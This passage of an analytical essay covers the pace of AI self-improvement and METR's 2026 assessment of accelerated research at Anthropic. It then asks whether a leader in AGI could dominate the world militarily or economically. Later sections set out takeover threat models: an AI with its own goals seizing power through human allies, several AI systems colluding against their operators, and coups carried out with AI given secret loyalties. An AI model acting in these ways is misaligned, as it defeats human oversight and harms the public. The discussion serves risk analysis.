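Developers can improve an AI without training a new model by giving the existing one better tools or further training, as they do now. More efficient software can also shorten training runs, but developers must choose how much of the gain to use for speed and how much for a better model. If training becomes four times as efficient, a developer can produce the same model in a quarter of the time, a somewhat better model in half the time, or a much better model in the same time. Training time therefore slows an intelligence explosion but doesn't necessarily prevent one. It also makes Bostrom's fastest scenarios, which take hours or days, hard to believe if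 developers still build systems as they do today.

The supply of chips and electricity grows more slowly still, because chip factories and power stations take years to build. A rich company can outbid its rivals for what already exists. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*, reports that Anthropic's spending on short-term compute turned a $974 million profit one quarter into a loss the next. But AI companies together can't use more chips than the factories have made, and their AI systems doing research need the same chips as experiments and paying customers.

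The argument from r already assumes that the number of chips doesn't grow, so slow growth in chips can't refute it. The shortage matters if r turns out to be below 1, because the pace of AI will then depend on how fast the world can build hardware, and reaching superintelligence will take years or decades instead of months.

### Harder ideas and faster progress

People often object that research gets harder as the easy discoveries run out, and in the past it has. *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020) found that keeping up the doubling of chip density every two years took more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s.

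However, r already accounts for this rising difficulty, and returns can diminish a great deal without stopping the loop. In the chip example, density doubled about 20 times over those four decades while research effort doubled a little more than four times, which is nearly five doublings of density for each doubling of effort. If chips had been able to do the research themselves, and nothing else had been in short supply, chip progress would have exploded even though the research was getting much harder.

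The objection is stronger as a claim about the future. Software can only improve so much, because a given chip can only do so many useful calculations a second. r should fall as researchers approach that limit, though nobody knows how far away it is. An explosion could start with r = 2 and fizzle after five doublings.

In July 2026 two researchers at METR and seven other economists published *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, which models many of these constraints. Describing the work, METR (2026) writes that an acceleration might fade because of shortages of data, compute or experiments, or because AI might get better at research without improving much at anything else. The two METR researchers don't find the evidence for any of these overwhelming and say they cannot rule out a long and rapid acceleration. They are least certain about how much a more capable model speeds up the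 search for better algorithms.

### What METR measured at Anthropic

"Recursive self-improvement", the modern name for Good's loop, has several meanings. METR found that some people use it for any feedback from AI to AI research, others only when growth becomes faster than exponential, and others only when AI works with no human help. It has already begun in the first and loosest sense. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* uses the strictest sense, an AI that designs and develops its own successor fully autonomously, and says that this has not happened and is "not inevitable".

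The best evidence of how strong the feedback is comes from METR, whose staff worked inside Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026. They held about 15 interviews with key employees and saw unreleased figures on training, compute, headcount and models. Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* quotes their main conclusion that Anthropic's models are improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times.

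The central measurement uses Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale. Since October 2025, scores have risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Unreleased models account for part of this result. An earlier estimate of 1.7, which Anthropic published with its Haiku 5.5 model, did not include the newest models.

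METR is confident that growth in Anthropic's training compute did not speed up, so something else caused the acceleration. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports METR's rough estimate that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. Without AI's help, on the simplest reading, Anthropic would now be progressing about 1.2 times as fast as before instead of twice as fast. METR stresses that the estimate is very uncertain and that other causes probably played a large part in late 2025.

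Some reported figures are much higher. Mint's *Anthropic’s IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers* reports that the average Anthropic engineer contributed 45 times as much code per day in the third quarter of 2026 as in 2024. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, employees with access to the best internal model thought it made them about 12 times as productive, double their estimate from a few months earlier. METR treated those answers as very weak evidence because employees gave them in informal polls without much thought, and because an individual's speed-up is not the same as the company's.

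Having 45 times the code yields only twice the progress partly because writing code is only part of research, and partly because engineers who can produce code easily will write some that they would not have bothered with before. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, examined an earlier figure of eight times the code and concluded that coding agents had more than doubled what a researcher at Anthropic could do, assuming the new code was as good as the old and no wordier. Some of Kwa's colleagues disagree. Faster researchers also still have to wait for their experiments. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* estimates that a fourfold speed-up of the company's researchers and engineers would make AI progress only about 1.75 times as fast.

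### What Anthropic redacted

Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public material from METR's roughly 100-page report. It removed most of the evidence METR found most informative, including the analysis of possible bottlenecks. METR was free to publish its overall conclusions and to say where they depended on redacted material.

Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, defended the decision in a post quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He said the details were commercially sensitive and might show other developers how to go faster, which would make the risks worse. He accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. Both reasons are plausible, but an outsider can't tell how much each influenced the decision.

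Mowshowitz thinks METR is implying that the hidden evidence is stronger than the published evidence, but METR's own summary is more cautious. METR says that much of the redacted material had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organisations are very unsure how to fit it together. They saw no bottleneck that would stop further progress in the next 12 months, but they changed their minds about the bottlenecks several times as new information came in, and they aren't confident in their conclusion. That conclusion is the report's most important finding about whether the loop will run away, and one of the hardest to check.

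### A threshold met by expectation

Anthropic's safety policy, the Responsible Scaling Policy, includes a threshold for AI that greatly accelerates AI research. Under wording Anthropic clarified in April 2026, the test is roughly whether AI has doubled the rate of progress. A company can meet the threshold if it has observed such a speed-up or expects one.

Ajeya Cotra of METR wrote, in a comment that Mowshowitz quotes, that on her reading of the report Anthropic already seemed to have crossed the threshold. On 10 November, five days after METR published, Anthropic said in an amended filing for its share sale that it had met the threshold. It based this on its overall rate of progress and its expectations for future models, rather than on its observations of current ones.

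The two statements are closer than they sound. METR's best guess is that progress has doubled and that AI caused about 80% of the increase, which puts AI's own contribution slightly below a doubling. METR's figures are uncertain enough that AI's contribution could have reached a doubling or fallen just short. Anthropic, when it was about to sell shares, told investors that it expects its next models to speed up its research further. The company has better information than anyone else for making this forecast, but it also has a financial interest in being believed.

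### From a doubled pace to an explosion

Findings at Anthropic show that the loop in which AI helps build better AI began while AI was still an assistant, before any system had met most definitions of AGI. In Good's account, the loop begins only once a machine surpasses every human. McCandlish notes METR's conclusion that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to training on its own. If AI takes over research gradually, there may be no single day when progress leaps.

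However, we can't infer r from a doubled pace, because a doubling is a single change and an explosion requires the pace to keep rising. The published estimates rose from at least 1.5 with Anthropic's Opus 5.5 model to 1.7 and then 1.9 within about six weeks, but they cover much the same period, with more data each time. The increase shows estimates catching up with the actual pace, and isn't evidence that the pace itself was rising from week to week.

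One-time speedups in AI progress have happened before. Epoch AI found that three of four measures of AI ability sped up when developers introduced reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer. Progress on those three became two to three times as fast, while the fourth showed no acceleration. Better methods designed largely by people can explain the speedup without any feedback loop.

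Anthropic's index concentrates on tasks whose answers are easy to check, where AI was already strongest, but a superintelligence would have to excel at other tasks too. METR warns that Anthropic's progress before October 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make the later pace look more impressive than it was. METR also lists reasons the pace might be understated, including signs that some growth rates have risen again recently.

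No one has yet tested an explosion driven by software alone, because compute has kept growing. Davidson and Houlden assume that half of past progress came from compute and half from software. If the total rate of progress doubled while compute's contribution stayed the same, software's contribution must have tripled, which may make the result more striking than it first appears. But some of that software progress depended on experiments that needed the extra compute. The clearest sign of a software-driven explosion would be progress that kept speeding up at a company whose supply of chips had stopped growing.

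Until there is evidence like that, forecasts differ mainly in how they extrapolate the trend. Suppose superintelligence is ten years of progress away at the old pace. If the pace stays at double, getting there takes five years. If it doubles again every year, to four times the old pace in the second year and eight times in the third, getting there takes two and a half. Davidson and Houlden give a 20% chance to an outcome in which it would take less than one year. Ten years is only an illustration, since nobody knows the real distance. The pace of progress also determines how much of an advantage a lead of a few months gives.

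## Why might the first to build general AI dominate everyone else?

Some developer is nearly always ahead in AI, and so far a lead of a few months has brought customers and prestige rather than power over other countries. People who make the winner-takes-all argument think general AI will change that. Their argument has four premises:

1. A developer, country or bloc gets a lead.
2. The lead grows, or each month of it becomes worth more.
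3. The leader turns the lead into power before the follower catches up.
4. The leader uses that power to dominate everyone else, and keeps it.

All four have to hold. A leader might also dominate through economic growth alone, without threatening anyone, but most versions of the argument are about military or political power.

### What would count as dominating

Bostrom uses the term "decisive strategic advantage" for a level of superiority that would let its holder dominate the whole world. A country could have such an advantage and never use it.

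Whether a technology gives its owner a decisive advantage also depends on what everyone else has. As EA Forum's *Decisive strategic advantage* points out, a technology that would have let its owner conquer the world in the year 1000 might not be enough today, and dominating the world may be much harder than threatening to destroy it. The United States and Russia could each destroy a large part of the world, but neither can tell the other what to do.

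If someone used a decisive strategic advantage successfully, the result would be a singleton. *What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom, 2005) defines this as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level, which can prevent any internal or external threat to its supremacy and control major matters such as taxes and territory. A world dictatorship would be a singleton, but so would a democratic world republic, or a superintelligent machine that kept the peace and otherwise left people alone. Nations could also form one by agreement, without any one of them winning out over the others. Bostrom thinks intelligent life from Earth will more likely than not form a singleton eventually, which is a much weaker claim than that the first company or country to build general AI will run it.

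In *Evaluating Decisive Strategic Advantage*, Pimpale suggests a more practical test. A leader has a decisive advantage if it can stop everyone else from developing stronger technology than its own while it continues to improve, and might plausibly be willing to do so. Pimpale includes willingness because a weapon gives its owner little power if the owner would never use it, even in retaliation.

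### How much is a six-month lead worth?

The value of a lead depends on how fast AI is improving. If capability doubles every six months, a leader that is six months ahead is one doubling ahead, so its AI is twice as capable as the follower's. If capability doubles every month, the same lead is six doublings, and the leader's AI is 64 times as capable. In general:

Leader's capability ÷ follower's capability = 2^(lead ÷ doubling time)

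| Lead | Doubling every year | Doubling every six months | Doubling every three months | Doubling every month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 1.06 times | 1.12 times | 1.26 times | 2 times |
| 6 months | 1.4 times | 2 times | 4 times | 64 times |
| 12 months | 2 times | 4 times | 16 times | 4,096 times |

"Capability" here has to mean something countable, such as how many expert-level AI workers a company can run on a given number of chips. Having 64 times as many researchers would give a country a very large advantage in designing weapons or breaking into computers, though it wouldn't make the country 64 times as powerful.

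An intelligence explosion would turn a fixed lead in time into a growing advantage. Eth and Davidson's model can illustrate this with r = 2, a first doubling that takes six months, and a follower that goes through the same stages six months after the leader. When the leader finishes its first doubling, its software is twice as efficient as the follower's. When the leader finishes its fifth, nearly 17 months after it started, the follower is still six months behind but has completed only a little over two doublings, so the leader's software is about seven times as efficient.

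The calculation assumes that the follower gets no help from the leader's discoveries. If the follower can read about, buy or steal those discoveries, the lead shrinks.

### Could gradual progress be enough?

Bostrom originally pictured one project improving so suddenly that nobody could respond. In *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, Kokotajlo (2019) argued that one project could dominate even without sudden progress. He assumed that AI would bring something like the Industrial Revolution, with many competitors and no great jumps, but 10 to 100 times faster.

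Kokotajlo then argued that military technology went out of date so quickly that, at several points in the past 300 years, the strongest country could have conquered the world of 30 years earlier. For example, the Germany of 1939 would have had a huge advantage over all the armies of 1910 combined. A 30-year lead would therefore have been decisive, though no country ever had one over all its rivals. If everything happens 10 to 100 times faster, the equivalent lead is between about four months and three years, and technology companies do sometimes get that far ahead. He put the chance of a single project becoming able to take over the world at 30% or more.

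Kokotajlo argued that the leading project can pull ahead by using everything that others publish while keeping its own discoveries secret. He was replying to the usual objection that no single project can invent more than the rest of the world combined, and said that it doesn't have to. If the world publishes 900 useful ideas a year, the leader finds and hides another 100, and its nearest rival finds and hides 80, then the leader gains 1,000 ideas and the rival 980. The gap grows by 20 ideas a year, even though the leader finds less than a tenth of the total.

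Kokotajlo later found a serious mistake in this argument. In *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* he wrote "My original argument was wrong", because he had confused a lead measured in ideas with one measured in time. If the leader is 100 ideas ahead and the follower finds 100 a year, the lead is one year. If everyone then speeds up tenfold, the follower finds 100 ideas in about five weeks, and the leader must hide 1,000 to stay a year ahead. That is about as hard as stretching a one-year lead to ten years at the old pace.

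So faster progress doesn't help a leader whose discoveries are a small part of the total. He compares the two projects to cars that enter a motorway three seconds apart. If each car accelerates under its own power, the distance between them grows but they stay three seconds apart. If a strong wind provides most of the push for both, the time between them shrinks. The 64-fold advantage in the table requires the leader to make most of its own progress. Kokotajlo still guessed that a company doing 30% of the important research at the start could get a decisive advantage, and he stands by his claim about 30-year leads.

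That makes secrecy more important than speed. Companies already hide some of what they know, as Anthropic did when it redacted METR's report. It is much less clear whether a company could hide enough for long enough, since its staff can leave and its customers can study its products.

### The lesson of the Gulf War

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the best-known military case in his 2024 essay Situational Awareness. In 1991 Iraq had the fourth-largest army in the world and had had plenty of time to dig in. The American-led coalition was no larger, but its sensors, aircraft and guided weapons were 20 to 30 years ahead. It won the ground war in 100 hours. By Aschenbrenner's figures, the coalition lost 292 people and 31 tanks, while Iraq lost between 20,000 and 50,000 people and more than 3,000 tanks.

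He expects superintelligence to compress a century of military progress into less than a decade. At ten times the normal speed, a lead of two or three years would equal the coalition's lead of 20 or 30 years. If an intelligence explosion is fast enough, he thinks a lead of months might suffice.

The comparison shows that a technological lead can matter far more than numbers, and that the technology doesn't have to be magical. But by 1991 the coalition had already built its weapons and trained people to use them. A country whose AI had just designed a better tank would still have to build the tanks and train their crews. The coalition also drove Iraq out of Kuwait without trying to govern Iraq. When the United States did try after 2003, it spent years fighting insurgents whose weapons were far worse than its own.

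Iraq also had no nuclear weapons, which is the biggest difference between Iraq and the countries that a leader in AI would have to dominate.

### Can a lead in AI defeat nuclear weapons?

Nuclear deterrence works because each side expects that attacking the other would bring unacceptable damage in return. It depends on a *second-strike capability*, meaning that enough of a country's weapons would survive a surprise attack for it to retaliate. Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani, who work on technology and national security, apply this to AI in a 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers-advice organisation. They point out that the American economy is about 15 times the size of Russia's, yet the United States has little leverage over matters that Russia cares about enough to risk a nuclear war. They argue that this limit would remain even if AI made the American economy larger still.

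A leader in AI could overcome a rival's nuclear deterrent in three general ways. It could destroy all of the rival's nuclear weapons at once, cut the communications the rival needs to order a launch, or build defences that stop the missiles. Aschenbrenner thinks superintelligence would make the leader strong enough to disarm a nuclear rival without heavy losses.

Destroying all of a country's nuclear weapons is very hard because the attacker must be nearly certain of getting every one. Suppose a country has 50 hidden missile launchers, and an attacker has a 99% chance of destroying each one, independently of the others. The chance of destroying all 50 is only about 61%. To be 99% sure of destroying them all, the attacker would need a success rate of about 99.98% on each. Missing even one target could be disastrous, because a single submarine can carry as many as 200 warheads. The attacker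 also can't rehearse the whole operation. Lalwani doubts that a president would simply trust an AI system's report of where every Chinese nuclear weapon was.

James Fearon, a political scientist cited by Rendall and colleagues, argues that countermeasures could thwart such attacks and that even a superintelligence would struggle to overcome them. Modern War Institute's *An Algorithmic Loosening of the Atomic Screw* makes a similar point about hiding and finding weapons. AI helps analysts search sensor data, but it also helps defenders produce decoys and false signals.

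Still, these replies depend on the defender having time. Winter-Levy cites research by Tom Stefanick, who expects missile submarines to remain dependable for at least 20 years, but 20 years of technological progress would take two years at ten times the usual pace. Pimpale (2026) warns in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* that a large enough AI lead could change the balance, and Lalwani accepts that a very fast takeoff might too. A follower a few months behind would have good AI of its own to help with countermeasures, but one several years behind might not know what it needed to counter.

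There is some historical reason to think that a brief opening wouldn't be enough. At times between the 1960s and the 1980s, the American navy was rather good at tracking Soviet submarines. The United States didn't attack, and it would have had to deal with the Soviet Union's land-based missiles and bombers at the same time.

### The slowest thing the leader has to build

The formula for the value of a lead also applies to new sensors, interceptors and drones, but these have to be manufactured, and factory output doesn't double every month. For anything needed in large numbers, the doubling time of production matters more than the doubling time of AI. Suppose the leader's software doubles in efficiency every month while its weapons output doubles every year. A six-month lead then gives it 64 times the follower's software efficiency but only 1.4 times the follower's weapons output.

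The main reason to doubt that a lead of a few months would bring military domination is that new technology can take longer than that to change what armies can do. Jeffrey Ding and Allan Dafoe, whose work on earlier general-purpose technologies Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum cite, think countries are unlikely to turn advances in AI into military dominance quickly. On that view, military strength depends largely on having many of the weapons that matter most, and robotics has progressed more slowly than software. Armies also have to learn to use new weapons. Electricity took decades to spread through the economy, and the countries that gained most from such inventions were often the ones that absorbed them best.

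*Superpowers and AGI* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, likewise concludes that AGI "would not automatically convert to geopolitical dominance". A state would have to apply AGI to particular tasks, at a cost that made it better than the alternatives, and this would sometimes fail. CNAS still advises the United States to prepare to reverse-engineer or steal AGI if China gets it first.

Aschenbrenner answers that robots will build more robots, so production will also start to double quickly. That could happen, but the first robot factories need machines, minerals and electricity from the existing economy, and the follower can use the time it takes to build them. He also thinks the leader might skip the factories and disable a rival's forces by hacking. Hacking suits a short lead much better, because the leader's advantage is greatest in software. But Delaney notes in *Crucial Considerations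 in ASI Deterrence* that countries can keep their nuclear command systems physically disconnected from outside networks, and expects that even an ingenious attack might leave dozens of warheads ready to launch.

All this suggests that no single step in AI will be decisive. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum imagine AI passing through numbered levels of capability. It may take level 30 to dominate a rival at level 15, whereas people who favour a race tend to assume that reaching some level N is enough to dominate everyone at level N − 1. If the larger gap is needed, a leader that reached AGI a month before its rivals would not yet dominate them, and would have to keep widening the gap for years.

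### What the follower can do in the meantime

The cheapest way for a follower to close the gap is to steal the leader's model. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum describe a scale of five security levels, the highest of which can withstand the best-resourced state operations. People who study AI security generally put AI companies at level 2 or 3, and the companies can't reach level 5 with a few months of quick fixes. Aschenbrenner also warned in 2024 that China could steal the key methods or a finished model unless American laboratories tightly secured their work, so his argument for American dominance depends on their doing so.

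Kokotajlo cited the Manhattan Project to support his argument, because Soviet spies learned a great deal from it and the Soviet Union still took four more years to test a bomb. But the Soviets needed much of that time to produce the nuclear material, whereas a stolen model works as soon as the thief loads it onto suitable chips. How much the thief gains depends on how many chips it has. With a tenth of the leader's chips, it could run about a tenth as many copies, and its research would then go more slowly than the leader's.

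A follower could also sabotage the leader's data centres, or bomb them. Some strategists think the threat of such attacks will stop any country from racing to superintelligence alone, much as nuclear weapons deter invasion. Oscar Delaney, a researcher at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, splits this idea into three claims, with the United States as the leader and China as the follower:

- China will expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone builds superintelligence (70%).
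- If so, China will take action that delays American AI by at least six months (60%).
- If so, the United States will back down rather than risk a world war (60%).

Multiplying these estimates gives about 25%. They are personal judgements, but the structure is useful because it shows that China's decision would depend on what China believed, so it could attack to prevent a domination that was never going to happen. The second claim also matters on its own, because a six-month delay would wipe out a six-month lead even if the United States then refused to back down.

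A follower has good reasons not to strike the leader. It might start a war that it would lose, and it might expect to catch up anyway. No obvious event marks the point at which a rival's AI becomes intolerable, so the leader could expand its data centres a little at a time and never give the follower a clear reason to strike. Delaney replies to this last point that vague limits can still deter, as they do when Russian pilots fly near NATO borders without knowing exactly what would get them shot down.

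### Would a winning company stay in charge?

So far the leader has been a country, but companies build the most capable systems. A company that got far ahead would have no army, and its offices, chips and power lines would all be inside some country's borders. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, raised this in *Superintelligence 7*, an online discussion of Bostrom's chapter hosted by KatjaGrace (2014). He thought it much more likely that a government would confiscate a dominant firm's assets by force than that the firm would start taking the world's resources without serious consequences.

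Aschenbrenner also expects the American government to take some control of AGI development once it understands the stakes. The company's lead would then become the country's, and the company might not keep the profits. A state can get its way by revealing a new capability and threatening to use it, but a company would have to hide anything that would alarm its own government until it was ready to use it. Pimpale makes this point about capabilities that work only while they remain secret.

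But a company doesn't have to defeat a government to control it. In his review, Kokotajlo points out that small groups often gain control of large ones, and he imagines a corporation using advanced AI to gain influence over the American government through lobbying and activism. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025), in *AI-enabled coups*, examine the more extreme possibility that a few people, or just one, could use AI to seize a state.

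*AI-enabled coups* notes that even dictators rely on others today, because they need soldiers to fight for them and officials to carry out their orders. This has protected people from tyrants, since soldiers can refuse to fire on a crowd, and enough refusals can bring a ruler down. If AI systems do the work of the soldiers and officials, a ruler needs the cooperation of far fewer people.

The three researchers' summary for Forethought lists three conditions that would make such a coup more likely. Institutional leaders could make an AI workforce loyal to themselves instead of to the law. Somebody could give AI systems a secret loyalty that others would find hard to detect, even after the systems had spread through the government and armed forces. Or a few people could have exclusive access to AI that surpasses top human experts at strategy, weapons development and hacking. The people best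 placed to do any of this are leaders of AI projects, heads of state and military officials, and the researchers think a coup could happen even in an established democracy.

A coup probably requires a smaller AI lead than any other route to great power, because the plotters only need better AI than the people who would stop them, not better AI than every other country. Unless their AI is good enough to get round the armed forces, the country must already have handed important jobs to AI, especially military ones. The time this takes gives a government a chance to act. Davidson and colleagues recommend that AI projects audit their systems for hidden loyalties and share their most capable models with several institutions, and that governments buy AI for critical work from more than one supplier.

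A successful coup would win only one country, though, and its leaders would still face the same nuclear-armed foreign rivals. Putting AI under government control keeps a company from using it to seize power, but gives heads of state and generals better access to it.

### Four years with the only bomb

The United States is the only country in modern times to have had something like a decisive lead. It alone had the atomic bomb from July 1945 to August 1949, but it didn't use this monopoly to take over the world.

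American planners didn't know how long their nuclear monopoly would last, but decisions about diplomacy and where to keep troops depended on it, according to Asterisk's *How Long Until Armageddon?* President Harry Truman meant to keep the weapon as long as possible, but he was uneasy about using it again. In 1948 he told the head of the Atomic Energy Commission, "This isn't a military weapon," according to the Stimson Center's *80 Years with the Bomb*.

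The US government discussed other uses of its nuclear lead. Under the Baruch Plan of 1946, it offered to give up its bombs if every country accepted international control of atomic energy, but the Soviet Union refused. Some senior officers favoured a preventive war while the Soviet Union still had few bombs or no good way to deliver them, but according to Pimpale the idea never got beyond a strategy exercise. Dwight Eisenhower, who became president in 1953, was appalled by the number of people such a war would have killed.

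The United States might not have won such a war. In the discussion KatjaGrace hosted, one reader suggested that it could have bombed Soviet cities and gone on to dominate the world. Another replied that the Soviet Union had survived losing much of its territory, army and industry in 1941 and 1942, and might have responded to a few atomic bombs by overrunning the rest of Europe. If so, the nuclear monopoly was never a decisive strategic advantage, and the case shows only that a country can be the sole owner of a terrible weapon and still be unable to rule everyone else.

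Some differences make AI look less likely than the bomb to produce a single ruler. Nuclear weapons were an unusually sudden advance, because nuclear reactions release vastly more energy than chemical ones, with nothing in between. *The abruptness of nuclear weapons* argues that the case for a jump is much stronger for nuclear weapons than for any other technology. If AI improves more smoothly, the follower will have something nearly as good, though it may not know how far behind it is. Modern War Institute notes that American and British aircraft detected the first Soviet test by collecting radioactive dust on paper filters, and there is no comparable way to detect superintelligence.

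Other differences point the other way, and they seem to me more important.

A bomb can only destroy things, so using the nuclear monopoly in a war required killing enormous numbers of people, and that deterred Eisenhower. A leader in AI might be able to disable a rival's weapons or take control of its institutions with far fewer deaths, and so might feel less reason to hold back. AI can also help to build better AI, whereas having the bomb did little to speed up the design of better bombs.

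### Using the power and keeping it

A leader that could dominate everyone might still decide not to. Delaney distinguishes an advantage that makes victory nearly certain from one that also lets the leader win with almost no losses. A country with only the first kind could defeat its rivals but might lose a few cities, give up valuable trade, or divert resources from an economy that was growing extremely fast, so it could reasonably prefer to keep getting richer.

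The rivals couldn't rely on that, because the leader's earlier promises would be hard to enforce once nobody could put pressure on the leader. Delaney suggests that the United States could train its AI to refuse to help overthrow foreign governments and to block attempts to build a replacement without that rule, but he doubts that the country would accept such a strict limit on its own power.

Some people hope for a milder kind of dominance. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* quotes Dario Amodei's hope that democracies could turn superiority in AI into a lasting advantage and an "eternal 1991", a reference to the year the Soviet Union collapsed. The United States was far stronger than any other country after that collapse, but nobody stopped China from growing into a serious rival. Making such a lead permanent would require the much harsher step of preventing others from catching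 up.

Past empires and dictatorships ended because rivals overtook them, subjects rebelled, or rulers died and their successors quarrelled. Bostrom thought that surveillance and other security technologies might let a singleton prevent any challenge from within and so last indefinitely. Aschenbrenner fears the same of a dictator with robotic police who never disobey. Bostrom also pointed out that when a state adopts a ruinous policy today, its people can leave, and other states can learn from the mistake or overtake it. None of this would be possible if a singleton went wrong, because nobody would be outside it.

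AI removes some of the usual reasons why power doesn't last, but it adds a new one, because the winner could lose control of its AI. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum note that this danger doesn't end with the first AGI. The winner would have to keep control of every later and more capable system too, and one failure could be enough to end its rule.

### If the AI itself wins

In 2019, Kokotajlo worried mainly that an AI with goals of its own would take over from inside the leading project. He was less concerned that a group of people would take over the world, and thought that people who had built an obedient AI might choose not to.

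Walker, in *Superintelligent takeover*, a retelling of Bostrom's chapter, attributes the United States' restraint in the 1940s to very human considerations and thinks a dominant AI might have few of them. Its attitude to risk could also differ. A government offered a 50% chance of ruling the world and a 50% chance of destruction would almost certainly refuse. An AI that judged gambles purely by their average outcome might accept if its goals made ruling the world more than twice as valuable as what it already had.

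However, the AI would start from a weaker position than a state. It would have no territory or army, and its developers could switch it off if they noticed in time. It would also depend on chips, power stations and the people who maintain them. A nuclear war would destroy many of these, so the AI would have its own reasons to avoid one until it had robots that could replace them.

The AI could make up for some of this by working through people. The standard historical example is the Spanish conquest of the Aztec and Inca empires in the 16th century, in which a few hundred men defeated states of millions. Readers in the discussion of Bostrom's chapter objected that the Spaniards had help from disease and many local allies. Kokotajlo answered that an AI would have allies too. It might advise one side in a war between human factions and be in charge by the time the war ended.

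If an AI escapes control, being first may not matter, because that AI could come from the follower's laboratory as easily as from the leader's. Kokotajlo later thought that several powerful systems might join together against the people running them, in which case no developer would win.

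## Could an economic lead in AI become permanent?

A country that leads in AI might be able to dominate the world economy without threatening anyone. If its economy kept growing faster than every other country's, it would eventually produce nearly all of the world's output. Tom Davidson, who co-developed the r model of software progress, examines this possibility in Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), an essay he describes as speculative and tentative.

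### When bigger economies grow faster

In recent history, economies have grown roughly exponentially, doubling about every 30 years. Economies that grow exponentially at the same rate keep their relative sizes. For example, if the American economy is eight times the size of Britain's and both grow by 3% a year, it will still be eight times the size a century later.

Davidson expects AGI to change this because it would remove the limit on labour. A rich country can use its extra output to build more factories today, but it can't build more workers. Once AI and robots can do all the work, it can. The new workers produce more output, which pays for more workers, and growth speeds up as the economy gets bigger. His equation for this is

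Y(t) = Y₀ ÷ (1 − k × Y₀ × t)

Y₀ is the size of the economy at the start, t is the number of years since then, and k sets how strongly size affects growth. At any moment the growth rate is k times the size of the economy. Suppose k is 0.001 and two economies start at 30 and 20, so that the larger one grows at 3% a year and the smaller at 2%. After 30 years their sizes are:

Larger: 30 ÷ (1 − 0.001 × 30 × 30) = 30 ÷ 0.1 = 300

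Smaller: 20 ÷ (1 − 0.001 × 20 × 30) = 20 ÷ 0.4 = 50

The larger economy was 1.5 times the size of the smaller one and is now six times the size. Most of the change comes late:

| Year | Larger economy | Smaller economy | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30 | 20 | 1.5 |
| 10 | 43 | 25 | 1.7 |
| 20 | 75 | 33 | 2.25 |
| 30 | 300 | 50 | 6 |
| 33 | 3,000 | 59 | 51 |

Four months after the last row, the larger economy would be infinite, so the equation must stop holding before then.

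The smaller economy follows the same path as the larger one, 16 years and eight months behind. The delay stays the same but matters more over time, just as a six-month lead in AI matters more when AI improves faster. A footnote in Forethought's newsletter edition gives another example. At 3% growth, a country whose economy is 50% larger than its rival's is about 14 years ahead. If output later doubles every two years, those 14 years are seven doublings, and the leader's economy is 128 times the size of the follower's.

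### Trading with the rest of the world

The equation treats each country as a closed economy. But countries that trade extensively grow as one bloc, and the biggest bloc grows fastest. The United States produces about 25% of the world's output, so it would fall behind if all the other countries formed a bloc. With k again at 0.001 and starting economies of 25 and 75, the US share would fall to 10% within ten years.

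A country therefore needs more than half of the world economy before it can outgrow the rest. Davidson thinks a lead in AI could give the United States that share. Britain's share of world output rose eightfold during the Industrial Revolution. If the American economy grew eightfold relative to all others, its ratio to them would go from 1:3 to 8:3, giving it about 73% of world output. The same increase would give China two thirds.

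The comparison with Britain is generous, because a country can multiply its share of the world economy by eight only if it starts with less than an eighth. Britain must therefore have started small, with a far larger world to trade with. A bloc has an easier task, since the United States and its allies already produce more than half of the world's output.

No country makes everything it needs. The Dutch company ASML, for example, has a near-monopoly on the machines that print advanced chips. Davidson imagines a sudden end to trade that cuts every country's output to a third. A leader with more than half of the world economy would still have more than half. Recovering would take 44 years at 2.5% growth, but only 19 months if output doubled every year, so the leader might accept the loss. It could also withdraw from trade gradually, or threaten to withdraw to get better terms.

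This argument rests on the weak assumption that everyone's output falls by the same proportion. Suppose the leader produces 60 of the world's 100 units of output, and its output falls by 80% while everyone else's falls by 50%. The leader then produces 12 units and the others 20, so its share drops to less than 40%. A leader that depends on foreign machines to make its chips could easily lose more than the others.

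### Copying the leader

Davidson finds diffusion the hardest problem to address. Followers can copy technologies that a leader has to discover, which helped Japan and China grow much faster than the United States for long periods. When OpenAI announced o1, its first reasoning model, it published a graph showing that the model did better when it used more computing power to answer. Davidson thinks this announcement alone made similar systems much easier to build. Developers can also train their own models on the outputs of a model they pay to use, and anyone who buys a robot can take it apart to see how it works.

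To stop this, the leader's government would have to ban sales that make its own country richer. When an American AI company sells its services to a German manufacturer, both companies gain. The sale also spreads some knowledge of the technology in Germany, which reduces America's share of future output, but neither company has any reason to care about that.

The incentive to trade would be strong, because AI provides thinking, while most of the world's workers, factories and raw materials are outside the United States. Davidson expects American AI systems to teach workers in existing German factories how to build better robots. Those robots, and the robots they went on to build, would be in Germany.

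Davidson sees two ways a country might still block diffusion. A small group that had seized power with the help of obedient AI could forbid any deal it disliked. More probably, the United States and its allies would extend their chip export controls to outgrow authoritarian countries. He tentatively concludes that the leading country could outgrow the rest of the world, but only with a large, well-coordinated effort to keep its technology to itself.

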